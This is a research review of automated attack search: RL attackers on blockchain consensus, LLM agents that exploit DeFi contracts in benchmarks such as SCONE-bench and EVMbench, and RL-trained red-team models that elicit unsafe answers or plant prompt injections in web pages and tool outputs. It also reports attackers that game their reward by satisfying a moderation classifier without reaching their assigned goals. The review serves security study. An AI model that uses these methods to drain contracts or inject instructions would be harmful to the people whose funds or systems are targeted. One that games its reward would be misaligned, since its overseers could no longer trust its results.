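Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget (FFG) was a planned addition to Ethereum while it still used mining. Validators with deposits would vote on checkpoints, which were blocks at regular intervals. When a checkpoint received more than two-thirds of the votes, validators who had voted for it earned a reward, and those who had voted for a rival checkpoint at the same height lost part of their deposit. An earlier analysis found that honest voting was a Nash equilibrium for anyone with less than a third of the votes, but it covered only voting.

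Hou and colleagues let one player both mine and vote. In a common attack that SquirRL found, the attacker first mines two checkpoints in secret. When the honest miners publish their own checkpoint, the attacker releases the first of its two. It waits until the honest checkpoint has almost a third of the votes, then releases the rest of its chain, which is now the longer one. The remaining validators follow the rules and vote for the attacker's checkpoint, and those who already voted for the honest one pay a penalty.

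This raised the attacker's voting reward by up to 30%. The paper's abstract applies that figure to rewards in general, but mining in the model paid about ten times as much as voting, so a 30% increase in voting reward adds at most about 3% to total income. Hou and colleagues worry more that penalties could drive away enough honest validators to push the attacker's share of the votes past one-third, the point at which Casper is no longer secure.

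The simulation simplifies Casper. It has a checkpoint every 10 blocks instead of every 50, and honest votes arrive in random batches averaging about a tenth of the total. These choices could affect an attack that depends on acting just before a vote reaches one-third. They matter less for the more general finding that two reward systems can be safe separately and unsafe together.

### Large fees, bribes and a leak in a simulator

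SquirRL ignores transaction fees, which matter more each time Bitcoin halves its block reward, about every four years. Because fees vary, some blocks are worth much more than others, and a miner may prefer to displace a valuable block and collect its fees instead of building on it.

*WeRLman* (Bar-Zur, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2022) added occasional very large fees, called whale transactions, to the selfish-mining model. The resulting model had too many states to solve exactly, so the paper combined deep RL with the kind of tree search used in the Go program AlphaGo Zero. A survey by Li and colleagues puts the threshold for profitable selfish mining at about 25% today. *WeRLman* puts it at 20% after three halvings, 17% after four and 12% after five.

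*Deep Bribe* (Bar-Zur, Dori and colleagues, 2023) extends this work to "petty compliant" miners, who follow the protocol unless they can profit from a deviation that nobody could detect. A tie between two blocks gives them a chance to do this, because an outsider cannot tell which block a miner saw first. A selfish miner can bribe them to build on its block. With parameters estimated from Bitcoin, the threshold falls from 25% to 21% if half of the other miners are petty compliant, and to 19% if three-quarters are.

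The WeRLman thresholds turned out to be too low. *Bitcoin under Volatile Block Rewards* (Sarenche, Nikova and colleagues, 2024) reports that WeRLman's simulator added the next transaction to the waiting pool as soon as someone mined a block. The attacker's decision whether to publish could therefore depend on whether a whale was coming, which no real miner knows in advance.

Suppose the attacker has just mined an ordinary block. If it knows that a whale comes next, it can keep the block secret. If an honest miner then collects the whale, the attacker can release its block and try to displace the honest one, which would return the whale to the pool. If no whale is coming, the attacker publishes at once and risks nothing. Without this foresight, it would have to risk every ordinary block for an event that happens about once in a thousand blocks, and a small miner would lose too much that way.

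Sarenche and colleagues changed only when the new transaction appears, and the threshold rose but stayed below the threshold for fixed rewards. They also derived the threshold for the foresight strategy mathematically, and it matched the original simulator's threshold. This is strong evidence that the attacker's foresight caused the low figure. The comparison used an exact solver that came with WeRLman, so better training would not have removed the error. *Deep Bribe*'s thresholds will also be too low if its simulator adds transactions in the same way.

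The corrected model still allowed only two sizes of fee. Sarenche and colleagues built another in which a block's fees grow with the time since the previous block, because transactions pile up in the meantime. They found with an exact solver that selfish mining in this model can be profitable immediately, whereas with fixed rewards a selfish miner loses money for at least the first two weeks. As the block reward approaches zero, a miner who wins half of all ties needs only 16% of the mining power to profit, and some mining pools are already that large.

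That figure is for profit before Bitcoin adjusts its mining difficulty, so it isn't directly comparable with WeRLman's. It is also an upper bound, because the solver could handle only a limited number of states and let the attacker make decisions only when someone found a block. Sarenche and colleagues used RL to relax those limits, training attackers in a simulator fitted to historical records of waiting transactions.

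### BunnyFinder: attacks on real client software

In *BunnyFinder* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues avoided some of these modelling problems by running attacks on Prysm and Teku, two programs that Ethereum validators use. They set up a private test network with both programs and made some of the validators delay or alter their messages.

An attack lasts 96 time slots with 128 possible combinations of actions in each, which gives about 10²⁰² possible attacks. Li, Zhang and colleagues could not try them all, so they limited the search with three rules: messages never go out early, delays come in units of four seconds, and an attacker can alter only five fields of a block or vote. These rules produced 9,354 attack instances. Running them took about 120 hours according to the paper's introduction, and 145 according to its evaluation section.

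The software flagged 3,121 of the instances as incentive flaws. The criterion is loose, because it counts any instance where honest validators earn less than their fair share, even if the attacker also loses money.

| Outcome for the attacker | Outcome for honest validators | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Earns rewards | Earn less than their fair share | 2,586 |
| Pays penalties | Pay penalties | 466 |
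| Pays penalties | Earn less than their fair share | 67 |
| Earns rewards | Pay penalties | 2 |

People then took the most profitable fifth of each category, examined 300 instances by hand and grouped those that worked in similar ways. They recognised five known attacks. Li, Zhang and colleagues give this result little weight because they had based the generator on the basic moves of known attacks.

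The runs also uncovered three new attacks. One, the first known selfish-mining attack on Ethereum's current system, displaces honest blocks. Another, a variant of an earlier "staircase" attack, causes the network to discard honest validators' votes, so those validators pay penalties. In the third, called "pyrrhic victory", the attacker accepts a loss to inflict a larger one. In the most effective instance, it gave up 5.1% of its rewards while honest validators lost 19.9%. They also exposed two programming faults in Prysm: a deadlock that stopped validators from catching up with the network, and a log that recorded events that had not happened. A simplified simulator could not have found either fault. Ethereum's developers acknowledged all five findings.

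Li, Zhang and colleagues used RL only after this sorting, and they did not run it on the real software. They wrote a simplified simulation for each of two attacks and chose the states, actions and reward by hand. For selfish mining, they removed Ethereum's finality system and treated a block as final after eight slots. The reward combined the number of honest blocks displaced with the attacker's lead in votes, so it measured disruption more directly than profit. They then ran the optimised strategies on the test network.

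For the staircase variant, RL turned a fixed script into a conditional strategy. Ethereum validators know in advance when they will propose blocks, and the attacker learned to behave honestly unless its turns came at the right moments. Its success rate at reducing honest validators' rewards rose from 35% to 97%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also say that RL doubled the attack's profit, which is misleading because both sides were losing. RL reduced the attacker's average loss by about a sixth, from 34.7 to 28.9, while the honest validators' average loss grew from 48.1 to 56.1. Only the gap between the two averages doubled, from 13.4 to 27.2.

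The threshold given for the selfish-mining attack is also doubtful. The paper states that the attack is profitable for anyone with at least 13.4% of the stake, but solving its supporting inequality gives 40%. The attack did displace honest blocks on the test network, so the doubt is about how much stake an attacker needs.

### What a discovered attack proves

Anyone with the simulator can easily verify a profitable strategy by replaying it and counting the rewards, whether good training or luck produced it. A trained attacker can therefore prove that a simulated mechanism is insecure. This doesn't prove that the real mechanism is insecure, as the WeRLman thresholds show. BunnyFinder provides stronger evidence about the real mechanism because it uses real client software.

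A search that finds nothing proves much less. There may be no attack, or the training may have failed. The features may also have left out information the attacker needed, or the list of actions may have left out a move that would have worked. More computing power can help only with failed training. Hou and colleagues compare SquirRL to a fuzzer, a program that feeds software unusual inputs to try to break it, which is useful even though it guarantees nothing. They also concede that people need domain knowledge to specify which classes of attack to search, which may limit how general the method is.

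RL's contribution varied widely. For a lone Bitcoin miner, it reproduced what an exact solver had already found. With several miners learning at once, it was essential because the exact solvers did not apply. In Casper, people supplied the idea of combining mining with voting, and RL worked out the timing. In BunnyFinder, generated scripts and human analysts found the attacks, and RL improved two of them. In all of these studies, RL used only the kinds of moves its designers had listed.

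A language model used for red-teaming might need less of this help, because it can write any text without anyone having to list its moves. People still have to build the environment, set the goals and choose the judge, and a mistake in any of these could distort a red team's findings as badly as foresight distorted WeRLman's. The check Sarenche and colleagues used would apply there too. They removed one piece of information that a real attacker would not have, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much of the attack's success remained.

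## Copied blockchains: finding profitable exploits in DeFi contracts

SquirRL and WeRLman both learned in hand-written simulators, and one mistake in the simulator changed WeRLman's thresholds. Researchers who study smart contracts can avoid much of this risk by running the real code on a copy of the blockchain, since the contracts and their balances are public. This private copy, called a forked chain, starts from the blockchain's state at a chosen block, and transactions on it don't affect the real blockchain.

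### How a forked chain measures profit

SCONE-bench tests AI agents on copied blockchains. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built it in 2025 through Anthropic's fellows programme and the research programme MATS. For each target contract, the software starts a local blockchain in a sealed container and loads the real chain's state at a chosen block. It gives the agent an account, runs the agent's script, and compares the account's balance before and after. The attempt succeeds if the balance has risen by at least 0.1 of the chain's own token (ether on Ethereum, BNB on Binance Smart Chain). This threshold stops an agent from passing by exploiting tiny price differences between exchanges.

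The reward is the final balance minus the starting balance. It is unusually clear because no judge has to decide whether the attack worked, and it is close to the harm people care about, which is stolen money. Contracts are deterministic, so anyone can repeat the result. Failed attempts use only computing time.

But profit is also a sparse reward, unlike the frequent rewards that made mining a good fit for RL. If an attack needs four calls in a particular order, a program that gets three of them right gets no more reward than one that calls functions at random.

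The copy also has no other traders to react or spot the opportunity first, so the measured profit is what an attacker could have made without competition. And a balance can rise for reasons other than the flaw the researchers had in mind.

### Graphs and solvers

The early profit-seeking tools did not use RL. *On the Just-In-Time Discovery of Profit-Generating Transactions in DeFi Protocols* (Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2021) presented two, both called DeFiPoser. The state was the trader's balances plus the relevant values stored in the contracts. The actions were 96 operations, such as trades, on DeFi services. The aim was to end with as much as possible of one chosen currency and the same amount of everything else. Four different actions out of 96 can be chosen and ordered in about 80 million ways, before choosing the amounts.

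The tool DeFiPoser-ARB searched only for loops of trades that end in the currency they began with. It built a graph in which each asset was a point and each available trade was an arrow with the weight −log(price). Suppose one A buys 2 B, one B buys 0.6 C and one C buys 0.9 A. The loop turns one A into 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.08 A, and its weights add up to about −0.693 + 0.511 + 0.105 = −0.077. A loop makes money exactly when its total weight is negative, and a standard algorithm from the 1950s finds such loops quickly.

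The amount traded matters too, because most of these exchanges set prices by a formula. An exchange that holds x of token X and y of token Y keeps x × y constant. If it holds 100 of each and charges no fees, someone who sells 1 X gets 0.99 Y, but someone who sells 100 X gets only 50 Y. The larger sale lowers the going price of X from 1 Y to 0.25 Y. This effect limits how much a trader can gain from a loop, so the tool also ran a local search for the best amount to trade. It also allows a large enough flash loan to distort a price that another contract relies on.

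The second tool, DeFiPoser-SMT, could handle attacks that were not simple loops. People described each DeFi service in logical formulas, and rules of thumb discarded most sequences of actions. A theorem prover then looked for amounts that would make the remaining sequences profitable. DeFiPoser-SMT found the bZx attack, worth about $480,000, and Zhou and colleagues calculated that the opportunity had been open for 69 days.

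Zhou and colleagues checked the strategies on a local blockchain that mirrored the real one. They estimated that over 150 days the loops would have earned about $1.64 million and the theorem prover's trades about $621,000. They assumed that the trader could always get a transaction in ahead of its competitors. Both tools took about six seconds per block on average, less than half the time Ethereum then took to produce one. The researchers gave up any guarantee of finding the best trade to get this speed.

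The paper did use a Markov decision process, but for a different purpose, to calculate when a miner would rather rewrite the chain than let someone else keep such a profit. A miner with 10% of the mining power would do so when the profit exceeded four times the block reward. The tools found trades worth up to 874 times the block reward, so a badly designed contract can endanger the consensus protocol underneath it.

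*FORAY* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) improved on this approach, again without RL. It translates contracts into a small language of financial operations such as lend, borrow, pay and swap, and builds a graph of how tokens can flow between them. A person states the goal, such as manipulating a price. The program finds routes through the graph that might reach it, leaves the amounts blank, and uses a solver to fill them in. When a candidate attack fails, the program records the cause to avoid repeating the mistake.

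Wen and colleagues tested FORAY on 34 real attacks on faulty financial logic from 2022 and 2023. It reproduced 27, compared with 11 for ItyFuzz, a leading fuzzer, and 3 for Halmos, a general-purpose symbolic tool. FORAY took 106 seconds on average, while Halmos took more than two hours. FORAY also found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities on BNB Chain. The gain came from financial knowledge that people had built into its language, which left far fewer sequences to try. A solver also needs no partial rewards, because it works backwards from the goal.

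### Fuzzing, and what RL added to it

Fuzzing needs less advance knowledge of the target. *Are We There Yet?*, a review by Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), describes the usual loop, in which the fuzzer starts with some transaction sequences, alters them, runs them, and keeps the ones that score better. Many fuzzers score by how much of the contract's code has run, and some by how close an input came to passing a test in the code. The score is rarely profit. Measuring closeness gives partial credit to an attack that doesn't work yet. If a function requires a payment of at least 100, for example, a payment of 99 scores higher than a payment of 5, although both fail.

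A contract also does not crash when someone steals from it, so fuzzers use rules, called test oracles, to flag runs that match a known pattern, such as a stranger withdrawing funds.

*Effectively Generating Vulnerable Transaction Sequences in Smart Contracts with Reinforcement Learning-guided Fuzzing* (Su, Dai and colleagues, 2022) added RL. Its tool, RLF, uses deep Q-learning, the same family of algorithm as SquirRL's lone attacker, with a memory for earlier steps. The paper's motivating example is a fundraising contract that a thief can empty only by making four calls in the right order, which an earlier tool failed to find within 30 minutes. RLF sorts a contract's functions into five groups according to whether they receive money, send money or call other contracts, change stored data, or destroy the contract. At each step the network picks a group, and the program then randomly picks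 a function from that group and randomly fills in most of the inputs.

The reward for each step is

R = α·R_bugs + (1 − α)·R_cov,

where R_bugs is 1 if any rule raises an alarm and 0 otherwise, R_cov is the share of code that has run, averaged over the groups, and α sets the balance between them. Su and colleagues included the second term because an agent rewarded only for alarms tends to find one vulnerable function and keep calling it, much as Perez and colleagues' attacker kept repeating itself. The remedy resembles Zhao and colleagues' reward for novelty.

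Su and colleagues report that RLF found 8% to 69% more vulnerabilities in 30 minutes than existing tools. Wu and colleagues later tested it independently, along with ten other fuzzers, on 2,000 contracts that they had carefully labelled. The most informative comparison is with ILF, an earlier fuzzer. RLF reuses ILF's test software and part of its network, but ILF was trained to imitate a slower expert program instead of by RL. The table also includes ConFuzzius, which uses program analysis and no machine learning. Each cell gives the number of correct alarms, then the number of false alarms, for the seven types of flaw that all three tools can detect.

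| Flaw | Contracts with it | ILF | RLF | ConFuzzius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract can be re-entered before it updates its records | 121 | 48 / 9 | 54 / 11 | 42 / 21 |
| Anyone can withdraw funds | 43 | 32 / 67 | 38 / 79 | 37 / 56 |
| Anyone can destroy the contract | 22 | 18 / 20 | 20 / 22 | 10 / 4 |
| Contract runs untrusted code | 29 | 18 / 1 | 20 / 1 | 22 / 0 |
| Payment depends on block data | 317 | 81 / 45 | 93 / 57 | 175 / 27 |
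| Funds can get stuck | 80 | 48 / 0 | 47 / 0 | 48 / 0 |
| Contract ignores a failed call | 188 | 13 / 3 | 13 / 3 | 76 / 27 |
| Total | 800 | 258 / 145 | 285 / 173 | 410 / 135 |

RL helped only a little, as RLF found about 10% more flaws than ILF but raised about 19% more false alarms. RLF did best on the first three types of flaw, where it beat both other tools. At least some of these flaws can be triggered only by making calls in the right order, which is the one thing RLF's network learns. ConFuzzius found far more flaws overall, mostly because of its large lead in two categories.

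Checking for profit would have been a stricter test than RLF's rules. For withdrawals, the category closest to theft, 79 of RLF's 117 alarms were false. During training, a false alarm earned the same reward as a real one. RLF also chooses inputs at random, which would be a handicap in DeFi, where an attack can depend on trading the right amount.

Wu and colleagues note that fuzzers which learn call sequences can give unstable results because they generalise poorly to contracts they haven't seen. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Fuzzing with Continuous Reflection for Smart Contracts Vulnerability Detection* (2025) adds that tools like RLF waste effort on invalid sequences because they start without any understanding of the program. *MADFuzz* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2024) takes the RL approach further by using several learning agents and aims to exploit flaws instead of only detecting them.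 But most of the prominent results since 2025 come from language models, which can read the code before trying an exploit.

### SCONE-bench

The attacker in SCONE-bench is a prompted general-purpose language model. It gets the contract's source code, a command line, a file editor, software for compiling contracts and sending transactions, and a tool that finds the best route for swapping tokens. It starts with a million ether or BNB. Few real attackers own that much, though they can borrow some of it through flash loans. The model has 60 minutes to write a script, and it can run drafts on the forked chain and use the results to revise them.

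The targets were 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum, Binance Smart Chain and Base. Xiao and colleagues took them from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of reproduced attacks, and left out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people. They tested ten models, with up to eight attempts per contract. Together, the models exploited 207 contracts, or 51%, taking $550.1 million in simulated funds.

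Many of those attacks were public before the models' training ended, so the models may have read about them. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at contracts exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together solved 19 of these problems, or 55.8%, which implies 34 in total. Their exploits were worth up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5, which had a later cutoff, solved 13 of 20 problems with exploits worth $3.7 million.

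Two of the 19 contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million total. Opus 4.5 took about $3.5 million of its $3.7 million from one of them, FPC. GPT-5 also exploited FPC but took only $1.12 million, because it attacked fewer of the places where the same flaw occurred. Xiao and colleagues prefer measuring dollars to success rates because a success rate would be the same for both results.

Dollar value is a worse measure of how hard an exploit was to find, though. Across 48 contracts exploited in 2025, the value of an attack was almost uncorrelated with the complexity of the code and seemed to depend mainly on how much money the contract held. Xiao and colleagues found that simulated revenue had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year, but a single contract that holds a lot of money can account for much of such a rise.

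They also ran a scan that didn't depend on past attacks. They began with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on Binance Smart Chain between April and October 2025 and kept those that issued a standard token, had traded recently, had published source code and had at least $1,000 available on exchanges. That left 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each had one attempt at every contract, and each found two exploitable flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation.

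Both flaws were simple mistakes. One was in a function meant only to estimate a user's rewards. The developers had forgotten to mark it as read-only, and each call credited the caller with tokens. The other was a missing check on who could collect certain fees. The GPT-5 scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so the two exploits together made a net profit of only $218. Xiao and colleagues regard the cost as a rough upper bound, because a real attacker could filter out more of the unpromising contracts first. They ran everything in simulation, but a thief used the second flaw four days after the discovery.

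*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) added 12 new problems, all from attacks reported after January 1, 2026, which is later than every tested model's knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, again given eight attempts at each problem, exploited all 12, taking $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. The update estimates a doubling time of 0.7 months for models since Opus 4.5 and 1.1 months for earlier models. The original post had estimated 1.3 months for the whole year. With so few contracts, Mythos Preview's success on all 12 is better evidence of progress than either of the new doubling times.

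### EVMbench and its critics

*Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark that OpenAI released in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm. It tests agents on three tasks: detecting flaws in a contract by writing an audit report, patching them without breaking the contract, and exploiting them by draining funds. Most of the flaws come from public contests in which independent auditors compete to find mistakes in code.

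EVMbench deploys the contracts on an empty local blockchain instead of a forked chain, and sometimes replaces real contracts with mock ones. A program still checks the outcome by replaying the agent's transactions, but the agent doesn't have to deal with the other contracts and balances that surround a real target.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on the exploit task, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) gives the best original scores as 45.6% for detection and 72.2% for exploitation. It also cites a patching score of 90.2% for GPT-5.2, but the model had been told which mechanism was broken. OpenAI says only that detection and patching both remained well short of complete.

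Accounts also differ on how many vulnerabilities the benchmark contains. OpenAI says 117, while Peng and colleagues and the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) say 120. Peng and colleagues mention that two versions of the EVMbench paper have slightly different figures. The two exploit scores, 72.2% and 71.0%, match 17.33 points out of 24 and 16.33 out of 23, so OpenAI may have removed three vulnerabilities, including one from the small set used for exploitation. The difference hardly affects the results, but the exploit score is based on only 23 or 24 problems.

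OpenZeppelin raised a more serious objection after reviewing the part of the dataset that the models were least likely to have seen in training. It found at least four entries labelled as high-severity flaws that nobody could exploit. In one, the supposed theft relied on a subtraction wrapping around below zero to give a huge number, but the contract's version of the programming language cancels any transaction in which that happens. In another, the demonstration checked an out-of-date balance and did not show that the contract would have undone the whole attack. An agent that correctly judged these contracts safe on those points would have lost marks.

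A test can therefore run and still be wrong if it checks the wrong number. Checking the final balance on a forked chain would have exposed the second mistake, because no money would have arrived.

OpenZeppelin also doubts that the rest of the dataset measures discovery. Most of the audits date from 2024 and 2025, and the best models' training data extended to mid-2025, so a model may have learned the audit reports in training even though EVMbench blocks web access during the test.

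Peng and colleagues tested both concerns about generality. First they reran EVMbench with more combinations of models and agent software. The best detection score was similar, at 47.5%, but the rankings changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on exploitation with 61.1%, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41.4% and 49.7%, more than 20 points below its original result. The team ran most combinations only once and reached the models through an intermediary service, so some of the difference may be noise, but a gap that large still makes GPT-5.3-Codex's original score hard to rely on.

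Then they collected 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026, when all the tested models had already been released. They forked each chain one block before the attack and gave each of five agents six hours per incident. An exploit counted only if it made a net profit. The best agent spotted the flaw in 13 of the 20 incidents graded for it, but none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents spent most of their time reading code and often gave up after failed transactions, or could not put the loans, approvals and trades together in the right order.

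That is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where models succeeded on more than half of the contracts exploited after their cutoffs. Peng and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, so weaker models don't explain the difference. The test conditions probably mattered more. SCONE-bench supplied a million tokens and a tool for finding trades, allowed eight attempts, and counted a contract as solved if any one of several models succeeded. Peng and colleagues' agents had one attempt each and had to obtain the tokens they needed for the attack. The incidents also differed, and nobody appears to have tested the same ones under both sets of conditions. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result in between, with a best exploit score of 43.7% on past attacks for agents that knew which function was at fault.

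Peng and colleagues' result of zero was not a lasting limit, because they tested the models of early 2026 and Mythos Preview later got a perfect score. The two results still show that an exploit rate depends on the test conditions as well as the model, even when the reward is as clear as a bank balance.

### Prompted agents and trained attackers

The agents in SCONE-bench and EVMbench are not RL attackers in the sense that SquirRL and RLF are, because the model stays the same throughout. An agent may run a script, see that it lost money and try something else. This resembles learning by trial and error, but the agent carries nothing over to the next contract. Profit determines whether an attempt counts and gives the agent feedback on its drafts, but it does not change the policy as it would in RL.

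Companies do use RL in the general training of these models, so it has probably contributed to their skill at coding and recovering from errors. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in revenue to such general abilities. The benchmarks can't separate the effect of RL from that of the rest of the training, and none tests the effect of training on DeFi exploits. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) also describes an agent built around language models.

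This makes the recent record weak evidence about RL search, but better evidence for the value of testing on a forked chain. Theorem provers and prompted language models have both found profitable attacks and confirmed them on copies of a blockchain, without being trained with profit as the reward. If red-teaming borrows anything from this work, a copy of the target in which a program can check the result of an attack looks more useful than any particular algorithm.

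A direct test of RL would train a copy of a language model on forked-chain profit and compare it with the original on later attacks, giving both the same number of attempts. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to report such a test. The closest is *Training State of the Art Vulnerability Discovery Agents through Reinforcement Learning*, by depthfirst, a company that sells security software. depthfirst trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on past smart-contract audits that did not overlap with EVMbench. The reward was the share of known flaws that the agent reported, so it learned to detect flaws rather than exploit them.

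When the results of eight runs were combined, the trained agent, dfs-mini1, found more of EVMbench's flaws than any of the leading models in the comparison, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. But EVMbench's detection task doesn't penalise false alarms, and depthfirst found that the agent reported more flaws per contract as training went on. Combining eight runs raises the score further, because it adds more guesses and every correct one counts. Some of the improvement is probably real, but the score doesn't measure how much. The company names exploitation as the natural next step, since an agent that has to carry out an attack can't benefit from a false alarm.

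The company also tested the trained agent on ordinary software, using an internal benchmark with tools, prompts and code that the agent had not seen in training. The agent did considerably better than the untrained model. This is close to a test of transfer to red-teaming, except that the target was not an AI system. The result would be more convincing if depthfirst had reported false alarms, because an agent could score higher on a test that ignores them just by reporting more problems. Also, both tasks involve reading a program to find a missing check, while an attacker targeting a language model usually has no such code to read and has to learn from how the model responds.

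## Experiments with attackers trained against language models

An attacker trained against a language model repeats the loop introduced earlier: it writes a test input, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes the attacker more likely to write text like its high-scoring attempts. The attacker needs only the target's answers, not its weights.

Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares attempts at the same goal. If attempt i earns reward r_i, the algorithm gives it an "advantage" of

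A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the attacker makes 16 attempts and the judge gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If four attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about 3.87, so training strongly reinforces a single lucky success. If none succeeds, every advantage is zero and these attempts teach the attacker nothing about that goal. The formula gives no extra advantage to a success that differs from the others.

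### Novelty rewards

The first RL attackers, in 2022, used an older algorithm but the same training loop. Perez and colleagues first sampled half a million questions from an untrained attacker, which drew 18,444 offensive replies. They fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that had worked, then trained it with RL. They tested three strengths of penalty for drifting from the starting model. The weakest penalty produced their best-known result, in which most questions contained the same word. With the strongest, the questions were about as varied and as provocative as those written by paid human adversaries.

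*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) directly rewarded the attacker for variety. When it removed that term from the reward, the attacker collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts, both when trained to elicit toxic answers and when trained to elicit untrue ones.

In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) blamed the repetition on a reward that gave the attacker no reason to look for new texts. They added a bonus for randomness and two novelty rewards, one for using different word sequences from earlier attempts and one for differing from them in meaning. They measured differences in meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about.

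In tests, the curiosity-driven attacker produced more varied attacks than an ordinary RL attacker and was at least as successful. Making the ordinary attacker choose its words more randomly helped less, because it still had no record of what it had tried. The curiosity-driven attacker also found 196 prompts that drew replies classified as toxic from a Llama 2 chat model. This result is weak because the classifier rated a harmless reply, which politely explained that a language model cannot become a doctor, as 94% likely to be toxic.

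Zhao and colleagues found that an attacker could keep getting the reward for new meanings by repeating one unusual text. The reward compared each text with the whole record of earlier attempts, so once the record was long, another repetition hardly changed the score. Their attacker, DiveR-CT, compares each text with only its 16 nearest neighbours in the record, so repeats soon get little reward. DiveR-CT also treats success as a threshold to meet, as described in the theory section.

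Attackers that succeed more often tend to be less varied, so Zhao and colleagues compared methods at similar success rates. At a success rate of about 87%, variety of wording was 0.04 for ordinary RL, 0.57 for the curiosity method and 0.75 for DiveR-CT. Variety of meaning was 0.03, 0.36 and 0.38, respectively. DiveR-CT clearly improved on the curiosity method in variety of wording, but its gain in variety of meaning was no larger than the variation between training runs.

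In a more practical test, Zhao and colleagues checked whether the attacks helped to repair the target. They fine-tuned copies of a small target model to refuse the successful attacks, training each group of copies on a different method's attacks. The copies trained on DiveR-CT's attacks were the most resistant to three separate sets of test prompts. This is better evidence for the method than any diversity score, because developers want varied attacks mainly to fix more faults.

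### Beutel and colleagues: choosing the goals first

In December 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI split the problem into two steps, first producing a varied list of goals and then training an attacker to achieve them. The goals did not have to come with working attacks, and a language model can easily write many different ones.

Each goal had an instruction for the attacker and a criterion for the judge. In one harmless example, the attacker was told to make the target urge the user to exercise every day, and the judge was asked whether the answer did so. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the goals for prompt injection. A language model extracted the goals for unsafe answers from a public Anthropic dataset of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot.

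The attacker made a series of attempts at each goal, five in training and ten in testing. It could see its earlier attempts and whether they had worked. Its reward was

R = R_success × R_example × R_difference × R_length.

For injections, R_success was only the judge's score on the question about the goal. For unsafe answers, it was the average of that score and a score from OpenAI's general moderation classifier. R_example applied only to the first attempt and rewarded similarity to a sample attack written for that goal. Because the samples differed from goal to goal, this kept the attacker from using the same text for all of them. R_difference applied to later attempts and was higher when an attempt was less like the most similar earlier one. R_length reduced the reward for long attacks, because the attacker had learned to make its attacks look varied by adding arbitrary text.

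Beutel and colleagues multiplied the four terms so that the attacker could not ignore any of them. For an attempt that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference, multiplying the two gives 0.09, while averaging them would give 0.5.

They also found that attacks with different goals could follow the same template but have different embeddings because their subjects differed. In one version, they therefore removed the part of the embedding that varied with the goal and measured how much the attacks differed in the remaining part, which they called style.

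The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5. In the injection experiment, Beutel and colleagues trained the attackers on text planted in web pages and tested them with new goals on text planted in the output of other software tools. They trained each method three times. The table shows averages over ten attempts per goal, and higher diversity figures mean more varied attacks. Two baselines have no injection results because they need one general judge for all goals.

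| Method | Injection: success | Injection: diversity | Injection: style diversity | Unsafe answers: success | Unsafe answers: diversity | Unsafe answers: style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker with one example | 2% | 0.23 | 0.78 | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary RL | – | – | – | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven RL | – | – | – | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| RL with a judge question and sample for each goal | 32% | 0.21 | 0.56 | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
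| Same, with credit for differing from past attempts | 42% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Same, with difference measured in style | 35% | 0.20 | 0.62 | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

When the goal was to elicit unsafe answers, the full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower than ordinary RL's, but its attacks were far more varied. The comparison with curiosity-driven RL is less certain because that method's success rate varied enormously between runs. Beutel and colleagues add that the curiosity-driven attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

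The injection results support the method less strongly. RL clearly made the attacks more successful, but the varied goals had already provided most of the diversity. The style reward raised style diversity from 0.56 to 0.62, but the three runs without it differed from one another by more than that. The last method was also trained on nearly the same style measure used to score it in the table.

The attackers seeking unsafe answers mostly ignored their assigned goals. The success rates in the table count any answer that the moderation classifier flagged. When success is measured by the judge's question about each goal, the single-attempt version succeeded only 15% of the time and the two multi-attempt versions 3%. Raising the moderation score, which made up half of R_success, was easier than achieving the goal. The attackers using injections did not ignore their goals, and there the question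 about the goal was the only measure of success, so choosing varied goals helps only if the reward depends on achieving them.

### Attackers that hold a conversation

Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues trained DialTree, an attacker that can exchange up to five messages with its target, in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025). During training, DialTree tries several messages at each turn, so the conversation branches like a tree, and the software discards branches that are malformed or off topic. A conversation gets a reward of 1 if a safety classifier scores any of the target's answers above 0.5 for harmfulness, and 0 otherwise.

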